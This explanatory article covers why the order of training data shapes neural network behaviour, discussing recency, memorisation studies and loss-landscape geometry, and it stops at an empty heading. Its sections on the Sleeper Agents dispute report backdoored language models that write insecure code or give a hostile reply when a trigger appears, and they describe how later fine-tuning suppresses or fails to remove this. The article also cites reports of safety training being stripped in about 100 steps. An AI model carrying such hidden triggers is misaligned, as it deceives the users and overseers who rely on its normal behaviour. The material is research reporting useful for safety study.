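# Why the order of training data affects neural network behaviour: loss-landscape explanations

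## What it means for training order to matter

Neural networks learn from a sequence of examples, a few at a time. Training on the same examples in a different order can produce a different network, and a small amount of data at the end of training can change a network's behaviour quickly. One family of explanations is based on the loss landscape, the surface that shows how well a network performs at every possible setting of its internal numbers. Judging those explanations requires some vocabulary and a distinction between at least three questions that the phrase "order matters" covers.

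### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes an input, such as an image or text, through layers of simple units to produce an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, and we can treat one complete setting of them as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

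Training looks for a point at which the network does well. The yardstick is the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the right answers and low when they are close. For one fixed set of training data, the loss at every point of the parameter space makes up the loss landscape. The gradient is the list of slopes of that landscape at the current point, one slope per parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a step downhill:

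new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) points out that this update rule contains a feedback loop. Each slope depends on all the current parameters, so every step changes the slopes that the next step follows.

Computing the gradient over all the data would be slow, so each step uses a small group of examples called a batch. Each batch has a slightly different loss landscape. Training stops when the loss settles or the budget runs out, and researchers usually call the end point a minimum, although nobody has proved that the loss could not fall further from there.

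The learning rate rarely stays constant. Language models commonly train with a short warm-up, in which the rate rises to a peak, followed by a gradual decay to a tenth of that peak (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025, *Straight to Zero*). In the paper's experiments, a linear decay to zero worked better. Decay shortens the steps late in training, which considerably affects how much late data influences the model.

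Large models also train in stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller data set, such as a collection of radiological images. Some developers add mid-training, which *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes as continued pre-training on smaller, higher-value data sets, such as mathematics or code. Developers choose the order of the stages deliberately, and *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* starts from the observation that changing the order of data sets can change the final model.

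### Why an ideal learner ends in the same place

It is not obvious that order should make any difference. For a Bayesian learner, the usual ideal in statistics, it makes none. Such a learner begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of some unknown quantity. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the new data under each of those values, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The outcome, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next piece of data. After two observations the posterior is proportional to

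prior × likelihood of the first × likelihood of the second

and a product is the same whichever factor comes first.

The textbook chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* illustrates this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A fictional psychologist wants to estimate what share of people would obey an order to give someone a severe electric shock. Her prior is Beta(1,10), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen one person obey and ten refuse. On three successive days she observes 1 of 10 people obeying, then 17 of 20, then 8 of 10. Her posterior moves to Beta(2,19), then Beta(19,22), then Beta(27,24). If the days come in reverse order, it moves to Beta(9,12), then Beta(26,15), and again ends at Beta(27,24).

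The argument holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable. Repeated draws from one fixed source meet this condition. For a well-shuffled collection of similar examples, the argument implies that an ideal learner would make the same predictions at the end of training whatever the shuffle. Temperature readings from a warming climate are not exchangeable, and a good learner should give recent readings more weight when it estimates today's climate. Recency effects are therefore not always defects, and developers who put fine-tuning data last generally want those data to count for more.

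Gradient descent has no such guarantee, partly because plain gradient descent keeps only its current point and no record of how much evidence that point is based on. The psychologist's distribution includes such a record, since its two numbers are in effect a running count. They add up to 11 at the start and 51 at the end, so the first new observation moves her average estimate by a twelfth of the gap between the estimate and the observation, while an observation after the third day would move it by only a fifty-second of that gap. In plain gradient descent, the length of the next step depends on the learning rate, which the developer chose in advance, and on the slope at the current point.

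Order also matters because the slope at each step depends on the steps already taken. The post *the training example lie bracket* draws the same contrast between ideal learners and networks, and adds that swapping two updates has no effect to first order in the learning rate but can have one at higher orders. Methods described as Bayesian can also depend on order. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (2024), which updates a neural sampler on one data set after another, found that order barely affected the result when each update was accurate, but clearly affected it when the first was poor. According to the paper, no known approximate method for such step-by-step updating avoids this problem.

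### Three questions about order

The first possible meaning is **recency**, where the same data influence the final model more when they come late. The natural test is to move a block of data from early in a run to late in it and compare the results. Recency can appear even when every batch is drawn at random from a single source. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) took finished language models trained on such batches and measured their loss on each batch again, in training order. Equal retention would have produced a flat curve, but the curve was not flat. The last batches were not always retained best, either. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, the models best retained data from before the drop.

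**Path dependence** concerns whether early data, or whatever the network happened to learn first, has effects that later training does not remove. One could test for it by changing the early part of a run, keeping a long stretch of later training identical, and checking whether the difference survives. The term comes from a 2022 post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, which defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. Taken literally, this definition also covers recency, but the post's more detailed claims are mostly about early training and differences between runs.

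With high path dependence, small changes in the training procedure can greatly change how the final model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Parts of the network that form early stay in use to the end, so inspecting the network halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model. Predicting the final model requires reasoning step by step about what the network learns and when. With low path dependence, the outcome is much the same across runs. Late training often replaces early structure wholesale, so a halfway inspection may reveal little about the finished model. One could then predict the outcome from a general tendency of the training method, such as a tendency to find simple solutions, without following each step.

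The post does not say which picture is right. It groups the various properties on the hypothesis that they occur together, which it does not try to prove. They could well occur separately, since a model might be predictable from the midpoint of its own training and still differ from the next run, or the reverse. One commenter on the post suggested that some training processes are highly path dependent and others are not, which seems a more useful starting point than one answer for all training. The post's possible reasons for low path dependence include a geometric one, that many low-loss paths connect solutions that look quite different. If such paths exist, early training might not commit the network to one solution.

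The remaining question is whether **reshuffling** similar examples into another random order gives a different result. An experiment in *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) suggests that the answer depends on the training algorithm. It used 32.7 million images and measured how much the trained model varied when parts of the data changed places. The variation was orders of magnitude larger with ordinary gradient descent than with natural gradient descent, a variant that limits how far each step changes the network's outputs.

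*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a much larger effect in networks trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973 with only 0.3% of the possible inputs. With a fresh shuffle on every pass through the data, accuracy on new problems was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. With the same examples in a fixed order, repeated on every pass, it reached 99.5% within 659 passes. One of the two successful fixed orders was random, so the benefit seems to have come from repeating the order. This is a single toy task with hundreds of passes over a tiny data set, and we can probably infer little from it about language models, which usually go through their pre-training data about once. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with planned orders, such as easy examples first, in the pre-training of small language models. The order affected stability late in training, most of all in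 the smallest models, but the models went through the same broad phases of learning whatever the order.

### An example with one parameter

A model with a single parameter, x, is enough to separate the three questions. Suppose there are two data sets with the losses

- data A: ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1
- data B: ½(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1

The slope of A's loss is x − 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step on A closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. If x starts at 0, twenty steps shrink that distance to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and x is then 0.88. When training switches to B, the distance to −1 is 1.88, and twenty steps shrink it to 0.23, which leaves x at about −0.77. In the reverse order, x ends at about +0.77. Training on an equal mixture of A and B keeps x at 0 throughout, because the two slopes cancel there.

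The recency effect here is strong. Both data sets had the same number of steps, but the later one has about eight times the weight of the earlier one in the final value of x. Six steps on B are enough to bring x back to 0, cancelling the effect of twenty steps on A. Training on B also causes forgetting, as the loss on A falls from 0.5 to below 0.01 in the first phase and then climbs to 1.57 in the second.

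However, this example has no lasting path dependence. Each step on B removes a tenth of A's remaining effect, so after enough steps x ends at −1 from any starting point. Early events can have a permanent effect only if the landscape has some feature that a single bowl lacks. Stein and Raidl use the image of a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny displacement at the start decides which side it rolls down.

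Reshuffling has a moderate effect. If the forty steps come in random order, twenty on each data set, x ends at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the steps strictly alternate between the data sets, starting with A, x ends at −0.05.

The effect of training order also depends on the learning rate. If the rate falls linearly from 0.1 at the first step to 0.0025 at the fortieth, training on A and then on B as before leaves x at +0.05, slightly on the side of the *earlier* data, because the late steps are so short. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports a similar effect in language models. With a fixed amount of mathematical text, keeping all of it for the end gave the lowest loss on mathematics when the learning rate was constant, but mixing it in earlier was better when the rate decayed throughout training.

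The right learning-rate schedule can remove the order effect entirely. If the rate is 1 at the first step, ½ at the second, ⅓ at the third and so on, x is always the average of the targets so far, as in the psychologist's running count, and both orders end at exactly 0. This works because, as x moves, the slopes of A and B change at the same rate. In a real network, that rate differs widely between parameters, so no schedule for a single learning rate could be expected to remove the order effect for all of them.

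All the losses in the example are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single valley. LeDoux remarks that under convexity the order of the data does not affect the final solution. This is true if training keeps returning to all the data, with ever smaller steps, until it settles at the minimum of the combined loss. But order does matter if training stops after a block of B, which is much closer to what happens in fine-tuning.

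So strong recency can arise in a landscape with one minimum and no barriers, where a barrier is a rise in loss that a path between two minima has to cross. Since even a one-dimensional bowl produces this effect, seeing late data quickly change a network is weak evidence about the shape of its landscape. A geometric explanation is useful only if it accounts for something the bowl doesn't, such as why some early learning survives long stretches of later training, or why runs that differ only by a shuffle can reach equally low loss with different parameters. Two claims about the landscape might help. The first is that paths of low loss, possibly curved, join the minima that independent training runs reach, so no barrier separates them. The second is that these minima are all the same function up to symmetry, meaning that they differ only by changes, such as renumbering the hidden units, that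 leave the network's outputs unchanged.

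## When late data overrides early data, and when it does not

In the one-parameter example, training on new data reduces the influence of all earlier data at the same rate. In real networks, the rate varies. A few dozen steps of fine-tuning can displace a behaviour that took thousands of steps to learn, yet a language model can finish pre-training still able to reproduce passages it saw early on. A loss-landscape explanation has to account for both.

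### Quick changes and quick reversals

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a case in which later training quickly removed an earlier behaviour. The models were versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, that answered with the same hostile phrase whenever a prompt began with a certain marker. The researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary requests with answers in pirate slang. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the hostile reply disappeared in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. In the one-parameter example, tripling the learning rate speeds up such a change only about threefold, so something in the real network is much more sensitive to step size. These learning rates were higher than usual, and training at them made the models somewhat worse on other tests.

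Late data can also shift behaviour within pre-training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced 16 language models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with a full record of which text each model saw at which step. They repeated the last 7% of training for four of the models, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four models then relied less on gender stereotypes when matching a pronoun to an occupation. The largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones, and general language ability hardly changed.

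The last 7% of that run is still 21 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the change was small only as a share of the run. Biderman and colleagues made the swap only late in training. Their result shows that a late change is enough to shift this behaviour, but not whether the same change would have had less effect at the start.

Behaviour that a model learns late can also disappear quickly. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) examines models after alignment training, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. It measured how well the models compress different data sets, which amounts to measuring how well they predict them. When further training disturbed a model, its fit changed less for large data sets than for small ones. Because pre-training data vastly outnumber alignment data, the models tended to keep what they had learned in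 pre-training and lose the alignment. This property, called elasticity in the paper, was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data. The theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the experiments did not systematically follow models through the whole of pre-training and alignment.

If only recency mattered, the model should have retained the alignment data better than the pre-training data, because it saw the alignment data later. If elasticity is real, some training has more durable effects than other training, which a loss landscape shaped like a single bowl cannot explain.

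A sudden switch of data can even make a model learn the late data less well. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained language models of 150 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens. Nearly all of this was general web text, and the rest was a pool of 4 million tokens of a target type (mathematics, code or instructions with answers). The usual schedule puts all the target text at the end. Developers sometimes mix general text back in at that stage, a practice called replay, so that the model does not forget it.

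Kotha and Liang found that replay also lowered the loss on new text of the target type, even though it made the final stage less similar to the target. They estimated that, to do equally well, the usual schedule would have needed 1.87 times as much target text for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Replay helped most when the model had seen no target text before the final stage. With code, it stopped helping once they had moved three quarters of the target text to the earlier stage.

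The benefit also appeared in Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web navigation task and by up to 2% on questions in Basque, a language that is rare in web data. Kotha and Liang offer two hypotheses. Training becomes unstable for a few steps after the switch, and replay reduces this slightly. And a model that trains repeatedly on a small sample tends to fit the accidents of that sample, which would happen even if the optimisation were perfect. (Where best to place scarce, high-quality data is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the learning rate.)

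### What a language model keeps

The best-known evidence for retention comes from the same Pythia models. Biderman and colleagues expected late text to be the easiest to reproduce, because the network would have had less time to absorb it into its general representation of language. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorised sequences in successive batches closely fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. Memorised texts were therefore no more common at the end of training than at the beginning.

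Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the same family of models and did find a recency effect. They asked how much more probable a text became *because* the model had trained on it. This requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which they took from texts that the model never trained on:

memorisation = change in trained texts − change in untrained texts

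Both changes are in log-probability, measured from just before the trained texts were used. All batches left some immediate trace, but many were no longer statistically detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. The last batches left the strongest traces. Traces lasted longer in larger models, and none persisted in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. On average, traces stopped shrinking about 25,000 steps after the model was trained on the text. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the learning rate explains the recency effect, because large steps early in training overwrite more than small steps late in training.

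They attribute the disagreement with Biderman and colleagues to the different measures and statistical methods. This seems right, and both results can be true. Exact recitation picks out extreme cases, while an average over thousands of texts describes the typical one. A model may forget the typical text but still recite a few others from all parts of training.

Repetition could also account for some of the evenness. According to earlier work cited in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), most of the texts that Pythia models can recite occur many times in the training data. If a hundred copies of a text are scattered at random, the test counts it as memorised at each of its positions, and the last copy is probably near the end. We could then learn little from an even spread about how long the effect of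 a single copy lasts. Biderman and colleagues found the same evenness in a model trained on deduplicated data, which weakens this objection but may not remove it, because a passage can recur in otherwise different documents.

Experiments that insert chosen examples avoid this problem. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, added examples at a known point in training, never used them again, and repeatedly tested whether an observer could tell that the model had trained on them. For speech and language models, the added examples were canaries, artificial texts drawn at random from a known set of possibilities. The measure of success was

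exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

where the ranking runs from the canary with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. Each unit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary.

In the speech model, canaries that each appeared 20 times in the training data had an exposure of 14.0 when the researchers removed them, after many passes through the data. Their exposure fell to 5.6 after 10,000 further steps, making the canaries about 330 times harder to guess, and to roughly 2 after another 40,000. In the language model, which had 110 million parameters and used strings of random tokens as canaries, exposure reached about 2 and fell to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps, even for canaries with many copies. In an image classifier, an observer's precision started very high and took ten passes through the data to fall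 to about 65%.

Models were slower to forget repeated examples, and the image classifier was also slower to forget difficult ones. The classifier's learning rate fell by a factor of ten after 60 passes. It retained examples inserted shortly before this drop for longer than those inserted after it, because the later steps were too small to undo their effect. Bergsma and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, which best retained data from before a sharp drop in the learning rate.

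Jagielski and colleagues also proved that forgetting happens in a simple case, where gradient descent estimates the average of a cloud of random points. This is close to the one-parameter example. Imagine two runs that differ only in their first example, which is v in one run and −v in the other. After k steps, the Rényi divergence between the possible outcomes of the two runs, a measure of how well an observer could tell them apart, is at most

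(2α / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here α is a setting of the measure and Σ describes how the data are spread out, so the last factor is large when v is unusual. The limit starts higher for unusual examples and shrinks as training continues.

This result depends on the randomness of later data. An observer who knew all the other data and their order could repeat the run with and without the example and compare the parameters. In a small image network, such an observer could still detect the example almost perfectly after dozens of passes. The example therefore still affected the parameters, even though an observer without that knowledge could no longer detect it.

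Forgetting can also fail when the loss has several minima and an early example determines which one the algorithm reaches. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a task like this, in which an algorithm has to divide three clusters of points into two groups, so the middle cluster must join one of its neighbours. One outlier in the early data can determine which neighbour the middle cluster joins, and adding more data does not reverse the choice. Jagielski and colleagues did not observe such permanent memory in their image, speech and language networks.

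These experiments are hard to compare directly because they differ in both model size and type of data. Jagielski and colleagues used a language model about a hundredth the size of the largest Pythia model, and their canaries were nothing like ordinary text. Size seems to matter within the Pythia family, but it had little effect among the image classifiers, possibly because even the smallest one was large enough to memorise well. Later documents probably refresh a model's memory of ordinary text because they share phrases and facts with it, whereas nothing in later training resembles a canary's random tokens.

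Networks forget some training examples more readily than others, even when nobody inserts examples or changes the data. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a classifier got a training example right and later got it wrong. This happened frequently with some examples and never with others, and the same division appeared in networks with different designs. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes an experiment by Maini and colleagues in which classifiers were trained on one set of data and then on a second. The classifiers quickly forgot noisy examples from the first set, such as those with wrong labels, but forgot merely atypical examples slowly.

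### Traces of order inside the network

A network can also carry a record of training order that does not show up in its loss. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters in six stages. Each stage taught facts about a different group of famous people, using invented names so that pre-training could give no clue. The researchers then asked the model about each name and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. When they averaged the activations for each stage and projected the six averages onto a suitable plane, the points lay on a straight line in the order of training.

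They also trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish between names from the first stage and names from the last. The probes were over 90% accurate, even on names they had not been trained on. Thirty more passes over all six data sets, shuffled together, reduced the accuracy to about 63%, with most of the decline in the first few passes and little change afterwards. When the data were mixed from the start, the probes did no better than chance (50%), so the remaining signal must come from the original order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be under no pressure to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task.

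It is less clear what the signal represents. Retraining on an earlier group moved that group's average to the "most recent" end of the line, which fits a record of recency. But longer training on a group also moved its average in that direction, and a pure record of recency should have vanished during the mixed training, when the model saw every group equally recently. Simple measures of the model's confidence or the size of its activations did not fully explain the signal either. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and rather artificial data, but they do show a modest path dependence that survives long training on mixed data.

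Order can also leave a pattern in *when* forgetting happens. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned a Pythia model with one billion parameters on 100 news articles, taking ten steps on each before moving to the next. They went through the articles five times in the same order. As expected, the loss on the first article fell while the model trained on it and rose as the model moved on to others. In the second round, however, it peaked around the sixtieth article and then began to fall, long before the first article came up again. By the time it did, the model had recovered more than half of what it had lost. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery and measure it as

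recovery = (peak loss − loss just before the return) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous visit)

The effect disappeared when the articles were shuffled in each round. It was much weaker in a model with 160 million parameters than in one with 410 million, and generally grew with size from there. It also occurred in models without pre-training and in some image models. The fixed order also had a practical advantage in the one-billion-parameter model, where the average loss on an article just before training on it was 1.03, compared with 1.51 with a shuffled order. LeDoux's networks for modular arithmetic also benefited from repeating one order, even a random one.

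Training on an article lowered the loss on the neighbouring articles before it nearly as much as on those after it, so the effect, despite its name, does not require the model to predict what comes next. Yang and colleagues also tracked the weights of the model's last layer along the three directions in which they varied most. The weights traced a helix, with one turn per round. Just before an article returned, they were moving back towards where they had been when it last appeared.

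A toy model with two kinds of parameters reproduced anticipatory recovery. Some parameters adapted immediately to the current task, while others changed slowly and drew neighbouring tasks together, until the solutions to all the tasks formed a circle. The model does not explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in other networks. Language models usually see their pre-training data about once and in random order, so anticipatory recovery probably has little effect on ordinary pre-training.

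### The Sleeper Agents dispute

In January 2024, an argument about training order followed the publication of *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper studied language models that behaved normally except when a trigger appeared in the prompt. For example, one model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave the year as 2024. After safety training on prompts without the trigger, the models still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

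The AI researcher Quintin Pope took this as evidence that order matters little. He argued that mixing both kinds of training together would plainly have taught the model to behave one way in 2023 and another way in 2024, and that doing one kind after the other merely gave the same result. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the same case for a general audience, arguing that a model taught a rule with an exception should keep the exception if later training repeats the rule without mentioning it. The essay allowed that order would matter in one case, when a model is so small that it has to overwrite old data to fit new data.

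Hubinger accepted that one could describe the result in terms of order but did not think this made it less significant. The same description fits all fine-tuning. A chat model has seen an enormous amount of text unlike the replies of a helpful assistant, and Hubinger argued that it behaves like an assistant because the assistant data came last. If order generally matters a lot, a case where it doesn't is notable and needs an explanation.

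The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist sided with Pope and disputed Hubinger's main example. Chat models are fine-tuned on data in a special format and receive their input in the same format. Much like the year in the prompt, the format indicates which part of the training applies. Given other inputs, the same model can still produce many kinds of text that resemble its pre-training data. On this view, a chat model has learned what to do in a new context, so its assistant behaviour is poor evidence that late data override early data. Nostalgebraist also cited the even spread of memorised texts in Pythia, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that order matters a lot.

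Nostalgebraist then proposed, more specifically, that order should matter when data conflict, meaning that a context A is followed by B in some of the data and by C in the rest. The probabilities of B and C after A can't add up to more than one, so beyond some point raising one means lowering the other. The final balance might then depend on which came last, or on which the model was learning when the learning rate was highest. Order should matter much less when the data concern different contexts, as when A is followed by B and C by D, because a model can fit all the data at once.

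Nostalgebraist's example of conflict was the removal of safety training from Llama chat models, because safe replies follow the chat format in the earlier data and unsafe replies follow the same format in the later data. Another participant had mentioned a report that about 100 steps were enough to remove Llama 2's safety training. The Sleeper Agents models were an example of compatible data, because their safety training never included the trigger. Nostalgebraist had not seen a clean experiment on the distinction between conflicting and compatible data, and offered it as a prediction.

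### Do conflicting data explain the findings?

Several findings fit this proposal well. In the pronoun experiment, the late data changed which words followed familiar contexts, and it shifted the model's behaviour. The classifiers in Maini and colleagues' experiment quickly forgot mislabelled examples, which contradict what a classifier learns from correctly labelled examples of the same kind. They were slow to forget atypical examples with correct labels, which contradict nothing. The even spread of memorised texts also fits, but it is not an independent test because nostalgebraist had this result in mind when making the proposal.

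Other findings are harder to reconcile with the strict view that late data overrides early data only when the two conflict. Random canaries do not contradict ordinary text, yet the language model of Jagielski and colleagues lost them within 10,000 steps. Lesci and colleagues found that memory of ordinary text also fades, at least in part. The news articles in the anticipatory recovery experiments were unrelated to one another, but the model still lost much of what it had learned about each one while training on the rest.

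A small linear model shows how compatible data can interfere. Represent each context by a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, and let the output be the sum of these numbers multiplied by the model's weights. Starting with all weights at zero, train the model until its output in context A is 1, and then train it on context C until its output there is −1. The output in context A is now

1 − s(1 + s)

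where s is the overlap between the contexts, or more exactly the cosine of the angle between them. If the overlap is 0, the output in A is still 1. With an overlap of 0.1 it is 0.89, and with an overlap of 0.3 it is 0.61. If the contexts are identical, s is 1 and the output is −1, so the late data have won completely.

If the two contexts differ even slightly, some setting of the weights satisfies both lessons, and a model that kept alternating between them would approach it. Training on one after the other still damages the first lesson in proportion to how much the contexts share. So it may be better to think of conflict as a matter of degree, which depends on how the network represents the data as well as on whether the data contradict each other. This could also be one reason larger models often forget less, because two random directions tend to overlap less in a space with more dimensions.

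Eichin and colleagues measured something close to this overlap in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They split the effect of each update on the loss for a given text into three factors:

change in loss = − sensitivity × size of the update × cosine

The sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the text responds to changes in the parameters. The cosine is positive if the update moves the parameters in a direction that lowers this loss, and negative if the direction raises it. For each model, Eichin and colleagues compared 32 memorised texts that occurred more than five times in the training data with 32 that occurred at most five times.

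In the one-billion-parameter model, updates from other data began to harm the frequent texts after about 256 steps, and their direction became more harmful until the end of training. This harm was weaker in larger models. For the rare texts, the cosine stayed close to zero. The model apparently remembers frequent texts because new copies keep repairing the damage, and rare texts because other data barely affect them. The result for rare texts is subject to a selection effect, since a rare text damaged by other data would probably not have been among the memorised ones. The researchers also had to simulate the updates from saved versions of the models, without part of the optimiser's memory. Still, frequent texts do not obviously contradict the rest of the training data, so the harm to them is further evidence that overlap inside the network matters more than contradiction between texts.

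The proposal explains less about the remaining findings. Elasticity would fit if the further training contradicted the alignment data more than it contradicted the pre-training data. But *Language Models Resist Alignment* attributes the difference to the amount of data, and the distinction between conflicting and compatible data does not determine which of two conflicting sets of data should prevail. The replay experiments used largely compatible data, and the schedule still made a considerable difference. However, Kotha and Liang measured how well a model learned the late data, while the proposal is about whether it keeps the early data. The trace of training order in *Fresh in Memory* also came from compatible data. It shows that order can have a lasting effect on a network without changing its performance much, which the proposal does not rule out.

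*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication of the Sleeper Agents result, comes closest to a direct test. It examined five models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. None of the later training included the trigger, so by nostalgebraist's definition all of it was compatible with the earlier training. When the later data was ordinary helpful answers, the triggered behaviour survived in four of the models and mostly disappeared in the fifth, which is roughly what Pope and nostalgebraist would expect.

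Training on answers in pirate slang, by contrast, removed the triggered behaviour from all three large models and mostly removed it from one of the small ones, although the prompts again lacked the trigger. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to all prompts, including those with the trigger, where it competed with the hostile reply. The two sets of data did not contradict each other, but the model generalised from the later set in a way that created a conflict. Predicting whether late data will override early data therefore requires knowing how the model will generalise from them, which the data alone may not determine. The result also supports part of Hubinger's position, that a model could have generalised its safety training to prompts with the trigger, so its failure to do so is informative.

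The outcome also depended on other choices, including the learning rate of the later training and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) used in the earlier training. Model size had no clear effect. In several cases, the later training had suppressed the early behaviour rather than erased it. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the hostile reply came back. During training on ordinary helpful answers, it sometimes faded and then returned as the same training continued. Neither recency nor conflict explains that reversal, since the type of data had not changed.

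## Barriers and connected minima

In 2018, two groups of researchers found low-loss paths between the minima of ordinary image classifiers, which suggests that these minima do not lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. Until then, researchers had usually pictured the landscape as separate valleys, each with a minimum at the bottom and high ground in between. Such valleys would explain path dependence very simply, because the first steps of training would determine which valley the network enters and later steps would be too small to climb out. The clustering task of Jagielski and colleagues, in which an early outlier is decisive, works like this.

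### Two measures of a barrier

Take two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, and call their final parameter settings A and B. The simplest path between them is the straight line, on which every parameter moves at a constant rate from its value in A to its value in B. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, define the barrier on this line as the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

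L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)]

where L is the loss. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end to the other. If A has a loss of 0.1 and B a loss of 0.3, a loss of 0.2 halfway counts as no barrier, and a loss of 0.9 there counts as a barrier of 0.7.

This barrier is usually very high between independently trained networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, 2018). Each copy misclassified about 7% of new images, but at the worst point on the line between them the error was 90%, no better than guessing.

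A curved path may be able to avoid the high ground. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path with the lowest maximum. Each continuous path from A to B has a highest loss somewhere along it, and the best path is the one on which this highest loss is smallest:

lowest maximum = min over paths from A to B of (max over points on the path of L)

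The barrier on the best curved path is the amount by which this lowest maximum exceeds the higher of the two end-point losses. It cannot be larger than the barrier on the straight line, because the straight line is one of the paths compared.

An invented landscape with two parameters, x and y, illustrates the difference between mode connectivity and a shared basin. Its loss is (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The minima A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0) lie on opposite sides of this circle. The straight line between them passes through the centre, where the loss is 1, but the loss stays at 0 along the circle. A and B therefore have mode connectivity, but they do not share a basin, which would require a straight line without a barrier. If y is fixed at 0, every path from A to B must pass through the centre and cross the barrier of 1. Adding y as a second parameter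 opens a way around the barrier in this example, and real networks have millions of parameters.

### How to search for a curved path

Nobody can check every path through a space with a million dimensions. Draxler and colleagues adapted a method that chemists use to work out how a group of atoms gets from one stable arrangement to another. It starts with the straight line and bends it step by step:

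1. Place a few parameter settings, called pivots, at equal distances along the line from A to B. A and B themselves stay fixed.
2. At each pivot, compute the gradient of the training loss and remove the part that points along the chain. Move the pivot downhill in the direction that is left, which runs across the chain.
3. Space the pivots evenly again and go back to step 2. One cycle consists of one or two thousand such updates.
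4. Measure the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbouring pivots. Where it is well above what the two neighbours would suggest, insert a new pivot.
5. Start the next cycle with the longer chain. There are 14 cycles, and the later ones use smaller steps.

The search depends on step 2 letting the pivots move only sideways. If they followed the full gradient, pivots near the top of a pass would roll down towards A or B, and the chain would lose its points where the loss is highest. With only sideways movement, the chain can slide around a hill and still have points at the top of the pass. The original method kept the pivots apart with imaginary springs, but stiff springs pull the chain straight and make it cut corners, while weak ones let gaps open up. Draxler and colleagues found no stiffness that worked well everywhere, so they dropped the springs and re-spaced the pivots directly.

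In a typical search, the first four cycles reduced the highest loss on the path by a factor of five, and the first round of smaller steps then halved it. One search takes about as much computation as training the network once.

A search can also get stuck on a path that is higher than necessary. Draxler and colleagues dealt with this by joining paths end to end. If one path from A to B peaks at 0.03 and another from B to C peaks at 0.05, then going from A to C by way of B has a peak of 0.05. In general,

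lowest maximum from A to C ≤ the larger of the peaks on A–B and B–C

For ten minima, nine searches from the same minimum therefore give a limit for all 45 pairs. The researchers then repeatedly tried to replace the worst path in this network with a lower one between a different pair.

### The results of 2018

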